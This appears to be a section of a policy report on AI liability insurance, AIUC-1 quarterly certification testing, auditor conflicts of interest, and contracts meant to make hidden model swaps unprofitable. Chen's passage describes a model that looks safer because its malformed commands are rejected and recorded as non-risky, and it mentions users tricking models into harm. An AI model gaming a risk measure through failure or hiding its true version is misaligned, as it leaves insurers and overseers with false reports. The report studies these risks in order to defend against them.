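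### What insurers ask about changes

An insurer that may have to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a financial reason to find out which version is in use. Commercial insurers often require customers to disclose relevant facts before cover begins, and some policies also require notice of material changes later. But no public AI insurance policy appears to specify whether replacing a model while keeping its name counts as a material change, and no published premiums seem to show how much reporting one would cost.

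*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) cites market sources reporting that insurance specifically for AI liability appeared during 2025 and 2026, with eight-figure limits for each organisation. Some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. A company that relies on a general policy may therefore have no cover for its model, whether or not it reports changes.

An insurer's obvious response to an undisclosed change is to refuse to pay a claim, but this is a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Suppose a provider has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 million claim, and the insurer would discover the hidden change and refuse payment half the time. The expected penalty is $0.2 million a year, too little to deter a provider that gains $5 million by staying silent. Refusing the claim can also leave injured people uncompensated if the provider can't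 afford to pay them.

The policyholder is often the deployer, which may not know that its provider has changed anything. A bank could promise its insurer to report every new model and unknowingly break that promise. A fair clause would require the bank to report only changes it knew about or could reasonably have discovered, and the bank would need its provider to notify it of those changes.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

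Insurers can also rely on certification, but some certificates give them little information about a changed model. Under UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), the service assesses a company's system for managing AI against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and does not certify a separate product or application. A new model would not in itself invalidate such a certificate, but the certificate was not evidence of how the old model behaved either.

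In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification for particular AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements on matters such as data leaks, harmful answers and unauthorised actions. Fin, which sells a certified agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months.

If a hidden change happens at a random time, the next quarterly test will come about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with six months for a yearly audit. Under the interval formula, three months is the best choice if the number of hidden changes a year multiplied by the yearly loss equals 32 times the price of a test. For a $50,000 test, that could mean two changes a year and a loss of $0.8 million for each year of reliance. AIUC-1's actual test prices do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether three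 months is a sensible interval.

AIUC-1 also has a rule for changes between tests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must internally test any system change that needs formal review or approval before they deploy it. This helps catch problems before customers receive the new version. But the company tests its own change, and the requirement may not apply to an update that it doesn't send for formal review.

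In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser also recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer who sees only the certificate in month eleven could be relying on findings almost a year old, even though a newer test exists.

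Zeltser's main concern is that the same organization, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company seeking certification also chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

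Schellman, the scheme's first authorised auditor, writes in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that AIUC's team also helps applicants find and fix gaps before it runs the tests. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between advising a company and auditing it. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice, but AIUC does not separate the two jobs.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This argument is reasonable if AIUC pays a large share of the claims, but AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test if another insurer pays most of them while AIUC earns fees and commissions. In advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC asked that conclusions about AI systems be "subject to appropriate refresh",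 which does not specify how soon a changed model needs another test.

### Contracts that reward accurate reports

Insurers could also write contracts that make false reports unprofitable. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) models a policy that charges the deployer for each risky action its agent takes, such as issuing a refund. A deployer could cheat by insuring a reliable model and running a less reliable one. Chen's proposed contract offers a menu of models with a schedule of penalties, and Chen proves that the deployer then never does worse by reporting the true model than by lying. The two options may be equally good, however, in which case the deployer might still report the wrong model.

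Chen also shows that an agent can look safer after a change because the agent has stopped working properly. When an agent writes a command in an invalid format, the software rejects it and records no risky action. In Chen's larger test, the model Kimi K2.5 made this kind of error about 36 per cent of the time. If the insurer treats rejected commands as safe and charges nothing for them, a deployer can profit from an unreliable model whenever the charge it avoids exceeds the value of the action plus the cost of the failure. With a $3 charge, a $2 value and a $0.50 failure cost, each failure leaves the deployer $0.50 better off than a success would. Chen proposes sending such failures to a person for review and charging a fee for each. In this example, a fee of $0.50 or more would remove the advantage.

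The contract rewards deployers only for reporting what they know, so it can't reveal a change that the provider has hidden from them. Chen adds that a contract nobody can cheat does not make the agent safe, because users can still trick an honestly reported model into causing harm.

Bauer's model suggests that insurers need to check what they insure, not only offer more money. It describes a professional firm, such as a group of radiologists, that promises to pay for errors in order to show that its staff can still catch an AI system's mistakes. The promise is believable only up to the amount that the firm and its insurer can pay. Bauer, who works for a compliance company, calculates how wide a range of client stakes one certificate can cover while still distinguishing competent firms from pretenders. With the best split of liability between firm and insurer, that range is proportional to:

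firm's own capital + (1 + insurer's mark-up) × audit precision × insurer's capacity

Audit precision is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals whether the firm is competent. Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer can pay $10 million and the mark-up is 20 per cent. With no auditing, the total is $1 million, and would stay there even if the insurer could pay $100 million. If audit precision is 50 per cent, the total rises to $7 million.

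Bauer studies human skill, so applying this to changed models is only an analogy. But the analogy fits a provider that advertises a large insurance policy alongside its audit certificate. If the insurer never checks which version is running, the policy may help pay for harm, but its size is no evidence that the certificate still applies to the model.
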